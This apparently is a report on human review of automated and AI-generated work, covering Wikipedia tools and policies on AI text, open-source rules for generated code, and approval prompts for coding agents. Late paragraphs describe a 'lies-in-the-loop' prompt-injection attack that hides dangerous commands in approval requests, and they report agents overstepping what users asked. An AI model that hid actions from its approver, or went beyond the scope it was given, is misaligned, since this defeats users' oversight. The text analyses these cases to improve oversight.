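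Huggle shows its user one edit, whereas Snuggle gathered a newcomer's recent activity into a "dossier". This included a graph of the newcomer's edits, with reverted ones marked, and icons for the messages they had received. Snuggle's users could put the newcomer in a good-faith, ambiguous or bad-faith list, which other users could see. Users could also send the newcomer a personal message, invite them to a help forum called the Teahouse, or report vandalism to administrators.

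Reviewers can avoid some obvious mistakes by looking at more than one of a person's edits. The paper gives the example of the Egyptian footballer Mohamed Homos, who usually goes by his surname. Huggle users often mistook edits about him for vandalism. A reviewer who saw that the same person had made several sensible edits about Egyptian football would be less likely to make that mistake.

About 1,000 people a day registered an account and made at least one edit, so Snuggle had to decide whom to show first. Its designers couldn't rank newcomers by how few reverts they had received, since they were looking for good newcomers whom others had wrongly reverted. They used STiki's vandalism scores for the newcomers' edits and calculated this ratio:

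`P(scores | desirable) × P(desirable) / (P(scores | undesirable) × P(undesirable))`

Suppose 80% of newcomers are desirable, so the starting odds that a newcomer is desirable are four to one. If a newcomer's scores are twice as common among undesirable newcomers as among desirable ones, the odds fall to two to one. Snuggle would rank that person below someone with more favourable scores, but its estimate would still be that they are more likely than not to be acting in good faith.

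The designers built the model using half of a set of 152 newcomers whom people had already classified by hand, and tested it on the other half. The model ranked a randomly chosen desirable newcomer above a randomly chosen undesirable one about 88% of the time. That is good for a model that used only the first session, though 76 people is a small test sample.

The method may also have reproduced some of the bias it was meant to correct, because STiki learned partly from reviewers' decisions. Snuggle may therefore have put newcomers near the bottom of the list if they made honest edits of a kind reviewers often mistook for vandalism.

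To see how people used Snuggle, the researchers invited 70 Wikipedians who already helped newcomers and interviewed 14 of them. Eleven had never used it. After a short introduction, all 14 took only seconds to find a newcomer who seemed to need help. One found a revert he thought was plainly wrong, moved the newcomer to the good-faith list, and sent an encouraging message.

Others were less comfortable. One didn't want to judge a person on such a limited history, and another felt that he was classifying patterns of edits rather than people. Several were happy to sort newcomers but preferred not to write to them. The researchers hadn't expected this, but it could be useful, because people who enjoy sorting could find newcomers for others to contact.

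The study shows experienced helpers could use Snuggle quickly. It had no comparison group and didn't follow the newcomers afterwards, so it can't show whether the tool kept any of them on Wikipedia. The interviewees were also unusually interested in helping, and a busy patroller might spend no longer on the same dossier than on a diff in Huggle.

### Suggested edits for newcomers

Newcomers sometimes check the software's proposals too. In the Wikimedia Foundation's "Add a link" and "Add an image" tasks, a model suggests a link or picture for an article, and a newcomer accepts or rejects it. Beginners can make these small edits without having to find a problem or learn much wikitext.

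It also relies on the least experienced editors to catch the model's mistakes. As in patrol work, revert rates are an uncertain guide to how well newcomers do this. If most suggestions are good, someone who accepts every one without reading it will have few edits reverted. An unnecessary link is also easy to overlook and may stay in an article for years.

A more direct test would mix in suggestions that experienced editors had already judged to be wrong, and measure how many the newcomers rejected. The software could show the correct answer right after each decision and keep the bad suggestions out of the articles. The same test would work for Huggle or AutoWikiBrowser users, and would distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones who happened to receive good suggestions.

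## Human approval of language-model text and AI agents' actions

A language model can draft several paragraphs with citations in a few seconds. Anyone who approves that text has far more to check than an AutoWikiBrowser user checking a spelling correction. The correction stands out in the diff, but a false sentence from a model usually reads as smoothly as a true one, so the reviewer may have to open the cited source to tell them apart.

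English Wikipedia first tried to make editors check language-model text. In March 2026 it barred most generated text from articles, even if someone had carefully reviewed it. Several large software projects have instead kept contributors responsible for generated code, and some AI agents prompt a person to approve individual actions.

### How G15 inferred that nobody had read a page

In August 2025 editors adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete some AI-generated pages, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. The rule is known as G15, its number among Wikipedia's criteria for speedy deletion. Bjork-James (2026), in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the original wording, which covered pages with at least one sign that "any reasonable human review" would have removed:

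- text that the chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on"
- references to works that implausibly don't exist
- nonsensical citations

An administrator can't see whether anyone read a page before saving it, so under G15 administrators judged this from the page itself. Editors applying the rule on bot-like editing make a similar judgment when they consider whether an attentive human would have made an error. If a page still contains the chatbot's greeting, almost certainly nobody read it properly, but a missing greeting doesn't show that anyone did, because someone may have quickly deleted it and checked nothing else.

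Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, a guide by volunteers who find and remove bad AI text, set out what the community expected in early 2026. Editors weren't supposed to generate whole articles with a model, but they could add generated text elsewhere on the site if they carefully reviewed it first and made sure it followed the rules.

As models improved, it became harder to tell when an editor hadn't reviewed their text. Ellia Lebleu, a founding member of the cleanup project, said invented references had become much rarer because models can now retrieve real sources, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*. She also said citations that don't support the text are extremely common. These are harder to catch, because a reviewer can use a quick search to find out that a book doesn't exist, but has to read a real book to find out that it doesn't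 contain the claim.

*Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reported that editors changed the speedy deletion criteria in August 2026 to cover "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" (LLM stands for large language model) and added more technical indicators. Administrators could now ask where a page came from instead of whether anyone had read it. The discussion left some doubt about templates and other code.

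The new wording is easier to apply, but it seems to allow the deletion of a page whose author checked every source but left one technical trace of the model. Even a very high score from an AI detector is not a valid reason on its own for speedy deletion, according to 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, a Taiwanese news report on the cleanup work.

### The guideline of March 2026

Before March 2026, English Wikipedia's only guideline on language models was that editors should not use them to generate new articles from scratch. According to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026), many editors regarded it as a placeholder. A new guideline replaced it on 20 March and bars editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions.

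Editors may ask a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and use some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content. Futurism quotes the guideline's warning that models can go beyond the request and change the meaning. According to Quartz, editors may also use a model to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know that language well enough to check the result.

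In both exceptions, the editor can compare the model's output with an existing text. Someone who wrote "may have founded the school" can see that the model changed it to "founded the school", and a translator can check the original sentence. An editor who asks for a new paragraph on an unfamiliar subject has no such text and would have to check every claim.

Futurism and Quartz both report the vote as 40 to 2, though Quartz relied on other outlets, and a count of 44 to 2 has also circulated. The difference doesn't affect the outcome, because editors decide by consensus. By either count, nearly all participants were in favor, but they were a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's editors.

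Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, made the proposal with help from the cleanup project. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues report in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* that she told 404 Media the mood had been shifting and cautious optimists had become worried. She also told Adair that an agent could run all day and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person, even one using a language model. TomWikiAssist, an agent that editors had blocked earlier that month, had edited at a human pace, so her argument was about what agents could do.

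#### The case against judging text by its origin

Unlike the rule on bot-like editing, the guideline allows or forbids text based on how it was written. This brings back disputes about proof, because an editor accused of using a model can deny it.

According to Bjork-James, some editors had argued for enforcing the existing rules whether or not someone used AI. That approach is fairer to careful editors. If every sentence in a paragraph is accurate and supported by its source, it is hard to explain to the person who checked it why the paragraph must be removed.

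Its weakness is that it leaves a lot of work to other people. Suppose an editor adds 100 generated paragraphs with five cited claims each, and checking a claim takes two minutes. Checking them all would take almost 17 hours, though generating the paragraphs might have taken the editor less than one. Existing rules against false or unsourced text work well only if volunteers have the time to find it. The ban is blunt, but it saves volunteers from having to prove each paragraph wrong.

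#### Who can review a model's text

There is some evidence that the people most likely to need a model's help are the least able to check its output. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models to edit. Experienced editors knew how to make the output fit Wikipedia's norms, and other editors generally responded well to their work. New editors relied on the models to fill gaps in their knowledge but lacked the skills to judge the output, and other editors often rejected what they added.

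Zhou and colleagues thought the models were also taking away the small tasks through which newcomers used to learn those skills. This is plausible, but the study relied mostly on what editors said about themselves and was too small to show how common either experience is. It also took place before the March guideline, when editors had to work out for themselves what was acceptable.

Experienced editors can still use models while doing the writing themselves. Bjork-James describes a test in which the Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer asked OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking to find errors in each day's featured article. In a month the model flagged 56 possible errors, and Bayer confirmed 38. Each time, he had one specific claim to check, and a wrong suggestion took him a few minutes but put nothing false into an article.

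### Enforcement since the ban

Checking AI-written text still depends heavily on people opening the cited sources. 林 describes an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* with AI-written passages that cited German and French works. The works existed but were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. A reviewer who only checked that the references were real would have approved the article.

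Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps university classes edit Wikipedia, found the same problem. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, its account of what it learned in 2025, reports that more than two-thirds of the articles flagged as AI-written in its programs failed verification, meaning that the cited sources didn't contain the claims. The report also counts 1,406 alerts about likely AI text from participants that year. Only 314 were about live articles. The rest were about drafts, exercises or other pages, where a teacher or volunteer could deal with the text before readers saw it.

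The best figures on whether the rules are working come from Lebleu's collaboration with Pangram, which makes AI-detection software. According to IBTimes UK, Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts on English Wikipedia as AI-generated in late 2025 and 15 or 16% in early 2026. Lebleu suggested that the decrease might be due to the new rules or to models improving faster than detectors.

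It is difficult to credit the March guideline with much of the change, because at least about half of early 2026 had passed before editors adopted it. G15 can't easily explain the change either, since it had been in force since August 2025, months earlier. Lebleu regards Pangram's figures as a very conservative lower bound, because the software produced no false positives when tested on Wikipedia text from before ChatGPT. That result is reassuring, though writing by people who have since picked up a chatbot's phrasing may be harder to classify.

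Most flagged submissions come from new editors, according to Lebleu, and many of these editors may not know the rule. Wikipedia's welcome messages now mention it. In September 2026 English Wikipedia also switched on Paste Check, which warns people who paste text directly from some chatbots. Warning people before they save is kinder than deleting their text afterwards, but Paste Check won't stop someone who retypes the text or removes the chatbot's hidden traces.

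#### Removing a person's edits together

Under Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, editors may revert a series of edits without review if the person who made them has a history of using AI. The edits must match, in timing and pattern, others that very likely came from a model. The person must also be blocked for AI use, be inactive, or have agreed to the cleanup, unless editors on a noticeboard have decided that removal is appropriate.

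If the person is the only significant author of an article, someone can nominate the whole article for deletion. If nobody has objected after five days, an uninvolved administrator checks the case. Any editor can restore the content, but must first review it closely against its sources, and becomes responsible for it.

This makes whoever wants to keep the text responsible for checking it. That is sensible when one person has added more than anyone else could read, though it will also remove some accurate material that nobody notices or wants to adopt.

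German Wikipedia voted 208 to 108 in February 2026 to ban AI-generated content, going further than the English edition. The ban covers discussion pages as well as articles, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. It also prohibits AI tools that make edits without a person reviewing each change. Some opponents wanted to require a two-thirds majority, which the proposal narrowly missed with 65.8%. Others warned that nobody could enforce the ban without reliable ways of detecting AI text.

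Administrators have enforced it on a large scale at least once. On 26 June 2026, one administrator deleted more than 150 articles between 00:48 and 01:57 without public discussion, according to Bluewin's *Über 150 Artikel in einer Nacht gelöscht*. Most came from one user who said he worked with ChatGPT and had created 377 articles in a few months. Other volunteers have since rewritten some of them.

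The administrator clicked quickly through a list to clean up a problem that fast editing had created, spending less than 28 seconds on each deletion. That is hardly enough time to read an article, but he may have examined the articles earlier, and evidence about how the user worked could justify removing that user's articles as a group.

### Open-source projects and code written by a model

Open-source software projects also accept work from strangers, but maintainers normally review a proposed change before it becomes part of the program. Generated code is therefore less likely to reach users unreviewed than generated text is to reach Wikipedia's readers unreviewed. The danger is that contributors will submit code they haven't read and leave the maintainers to find the mistakes.

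In early 2026, LLVM, a collection of software for building compilers, adopted a policy on AI tools that requires a "human in the loop". Contributors can use any tool they like, but must read and review everything it produces before asking anyone else to look at it. They are the authors of their contributions, are fully accountable for them, and should be able to answer questions about them.

Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, and the developers of the Linux kernel, its core, have similar rules:

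| Project | Who answers for generated code | How contributors disclose it | Limits on software acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | The contributor, who must review it first | A label if much of the contribution is generated | No agent may act in the project's spaces without a person's approval |
| Fedora (October 2025) | The contributor | Required if a significant part comes unchanged from a tool | AI may not be the sole or final judge of a contribution |
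| Linux kernel | The person who submits it | A tag that names the model and tools | An agent may not sign off a change |

By adding a "Signed-off-by" line to a Linux kernel change, a contributor legally certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. A model can't make that certification, so under the kernel's guidance only people may add the line, and they must also review the code. But the line doesn't prove that they reviewed it, just as a saved wiki edit doesn't prove that the editor checked it.

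These policies resemble AutoWikiBrowser's rule of full responsibility more than Wikipedia's ban on generated text. Treating code more leniently makes sense because compilers reject some faulty code, and tests can catch many errors before a maintainer spends any time on it. No program can yet reliably detect false statements in an encyclopedia. Automated checks on code are still limited, since code can pass every test and contain a security hole.

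LLVM's requirement to answer questions gives maintainers an easy way to check whether a contributor understands the change. It works less well if the contributor pastes the questions into a chatbot. The policy also bars people from using AI on the simple problems set aside for beginners, because those problems are meant to teach. This ban directly addresses the loss of practice that Zhou and colleagues saw among Wikipedia's newcomers.

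Other developers have proposed stricter rules. One proposal in the *General Resolution* on language models at Debian, another Linux-based project, would restrict direct contributions made with the models. Its supporters accepted that it could be hard to enforce and described it as a statement of intent that relied on members' good faith. In May 2026, a proposal for the programming language Rust sought to reduce both the use of language models within the project and the models' control over it.

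Trust is a reasonable basis for a rule among a few hundred developers who know one another, but a weaker one on a website where anyone can start editing within a minute. This may be why Wikipedia combined its rule with deletion procedures.

### Agents that ask before they act

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can read a project's files, change them and run commands on the user's computer. In its default mode, it asks for permission before many of these actions, much as AutoWikiBrowser waits for the user to click before saving an edit.

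In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of its AI agent's permission prompts. The company warned that users could stop paying close attention to what they were approving, a problem developers call approval fatigue.

The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, because a careful person supervising a good agent would also approve most requests. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day and two of them would do harm. A user who approves 93% of them turns down 14, which might include both harmful requests or neither. Planting some bad requests would distinguish careful users from those who press the same key every time, as it would for newcomers checking suggested links.

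#### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

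Anthropic interpreted this as a change in how people supervise. In its view, beginners approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but the figures could also reflect harder tasks or the departure of users who disliked the tool. They also don't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. An interruption can come too late, after the agent has deleted a file or sent a message.

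#### Whether approval catches mistakes

There is much less evidence on this. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people supervise an AI agent on everyday tasks with different levels of risk. People could improve the results by taking part in planning and execution, but they easily put too much trust in plans that only looked plausible.

People seem to be more selective about code they know well. In a 2025 study by the research organisation METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers used AI tools on their own projects. They accepted less than 44% of the AI-generated code, and three-quarters of them reported reading every line. The models have improved a great deal since then, and accepting code differs from permitting a command. But the study shows that people can reject much of what software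 proposes if they understand the work and have time to read it.

An attacker can also exploit the approval prompt. In 2025 researchers at the security company Checkmarx demonstrated what they called a "lies-in-the-loop" attack. They planted instructions in material that the agent would read, which led it to produce a long, harmless-looking request with the dangerous command pushed out of view. The user could still find the command by scrolling back. The demonstration shows that people can approve an action without having seen it, but not how often they would fall for this.

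Anthropic's auto mode uses another model to make many of these decisions. The model is meant to block actions that go beyond what the user asked for. In the company's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Whether auto mode is better than human approval depends on how many such actions people miss, which the 93% approval rate doesn't measure. Auto mode is almost certainly better than turning off every prompt, and probably worse than a careful expert who reads each one.

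Reducing the number of permission prompts may help more than urging people to read them. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, a restricted environment in which the agent can reach only certain files and websites. The company reported 84% fewer permission prompts in its own use. A user who sees 16 requests instead of 100 can more easily take each one seriously, but the benefit depends on the sandbox containing the actions that no longer need approval.

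### Automation bias and the limits of human oversight

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias can produce. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong suggestion, as when an AutoWikiBrowser user saves a bad correction. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software didn't point it out, as when a Huggle user overlooks damage that the program ranked low. A permission prompt can encourage both, since a user may approve a bad request and may assume that any action that doesn't trigger a prompt is safe.

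*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed decades of experiments, many on aviation tasks. It found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies of software that advises doctors. Wrong advice made incorrect decisions 26% more likely than they were with no advice. These studies predate language models, which can also generate fluent arguments for their suggestions, so the size of the effect may well differ.

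Telling users to review everything carefully is therefore a weak safeguard on its own. People stop looking closely partly because the software is usually right. If an agent makes one bad request in 500, a user could read prompts carefully for a week without finding a bad one.

#### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for a person to supervise an algorithm's decisions and argued that such rules can do harm. One of his two criticisms is that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. They are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they may follow it when they shouldn't or override it when it was right.

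The second follows from the first. If officials believe that a person will catch the errors, they may adopt a system that they would otherwise have considered too unreliable. The oversight then reassures them but does not protect against the errors. Elish's moral crumple zone explains who takes the blame after a failure, while Green is concerned with the earlier decision to use the system.

Green would require agencies to justify the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could review that justification before the agency went ahead. He would put the burden of proof on those who claim that a person in the loop makes a system safe, but he isn't calling for decisions without people.

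One answer to Green's criticism is that a person can be useful without being good at catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several other roles, including slowing a process down, taking responsibility for the result, and giving someone affected by a decision a human being to talk to. They argue that lawmakers should specify which role the person should play. This answer works for some oversight rules, but not for those whose stated purpose is to catch errors.

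*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz, Baum and colleagues, proposes four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to do the job, and the right intentions. An AutoWikiBrowser user correcting "Lousiana" can easily meet all four, but the same user approving a generated paragraph about a German beetle may lack access to the relevant facts unless they find the source and can read German.

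Green's argument doesn't apply very well to the older wiki tools, because Wikipedia never relied only on the person who approves an edit. Other editors can revert a bad edit, and the Bot Approvals Group's supervised trials come fairly close to what he recommends. The March guideline is also consistent with his argument, because editors decided that a promise of human review was not a good enough reason to allow generated text.

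The argument applies much more strongly to a company that gives its employees an agent and tells them to approve its actions. The company may never have measured how many bad actions the employees catch, and nobody outside the company will see the ones they miss.

### What agents can borrow from wiki tools

Coding agents can show a diff for a file, as a wiki does for a page, and a user can judge a small diff quickly. Commands are harder to judge, because a command such as "delete the temporary files" may be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another. An agent's designers could have it list the files a command would delete, which is closer to a diff than the command alone.

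Reverting also works well for files, provided the user keeps earlier versions. Programmers have long used version control systems for this, and an agent can work on a separate copy until somebody approves the result. Approving an edit with a quick click is tolerable on Wikipedia because mistakes are easy to revert and rarely permanent.

Many other actions have no revert button. An agent can't take back an email that someone has read, and a refund doesn't always undo a payment. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface appeared to be irreversible. This is encouraging, but a model made the classifications, and 0.8% of a million actions is 8,000. Individual approval prompts make most sense for these irreversible actions. If users also have to approve every harmless file search, they are more likely to approve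 the important requests out of habit.

Wikipedia's public logs let people who weren't involved in an edit notice a pattern, as when separate Huggle users built up the case against one vandal. Usually only an AI agent's user and the company that provides the agent can see its log. Businesses can't publish logs that contain customers' data or passwords, but they could have a second person check a random sample of the entries. This would also show whether the first person had properly checked the actions they approved.

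If an agent has its own limited credentials, its owner can withdraw its access as easily as an administrator can withdraw an editor's access to AutoWikiBrowser. If the agent uses its owner's main password for everything, the owner can't shut it out of one service without changing the password everywhere. Blocking an account stops only that account, and an operator may be able to restart the agent under another name.

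#### Long chains and changes too large to read

The edits in an AutoWikiBrowser run are separate, so if one correction in 50 is wrong, the other 49 are still good. An agent's steps often depend on one another, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each of 50 steps has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 64%. If a reviewer catches 90% of the errors as they occur, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 10%, which is still high for something like a bank transfer.

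A user who checks each of an agent's steps separately can also miss a problem caused by their combination. Reading a customer list may be fine, and so may sending a file to an outside address, but doing one after the other could leak private data. A Wikipedia reviewer rarely has this problem with a single edit, because the diff shows the whole change. An agent's user needs to know what the agent has already read and what it plans to do next.

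At the other extreme, an agent may work for an hour and ask for approval only at the end. If it has changed 4,000 lines of code and the user can carefully read 400 an hour, a proper review would take ten hours. Few people will spend that long on work they delegated to save time. Users may instead run the tests and read a summary, but if the agent wrote both, they could contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

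Betacommand had to propose large batches of edits before starting them, which suggests one way to oversee an AI agent's work. A user could approve the scope of a task in advance, have the agent stop if it needs to go beyond that scope, and review the work in pieces small enough to read. This would slow the agent down somewhat, as waiting for trial results already slows Wikipedia's bot operators.
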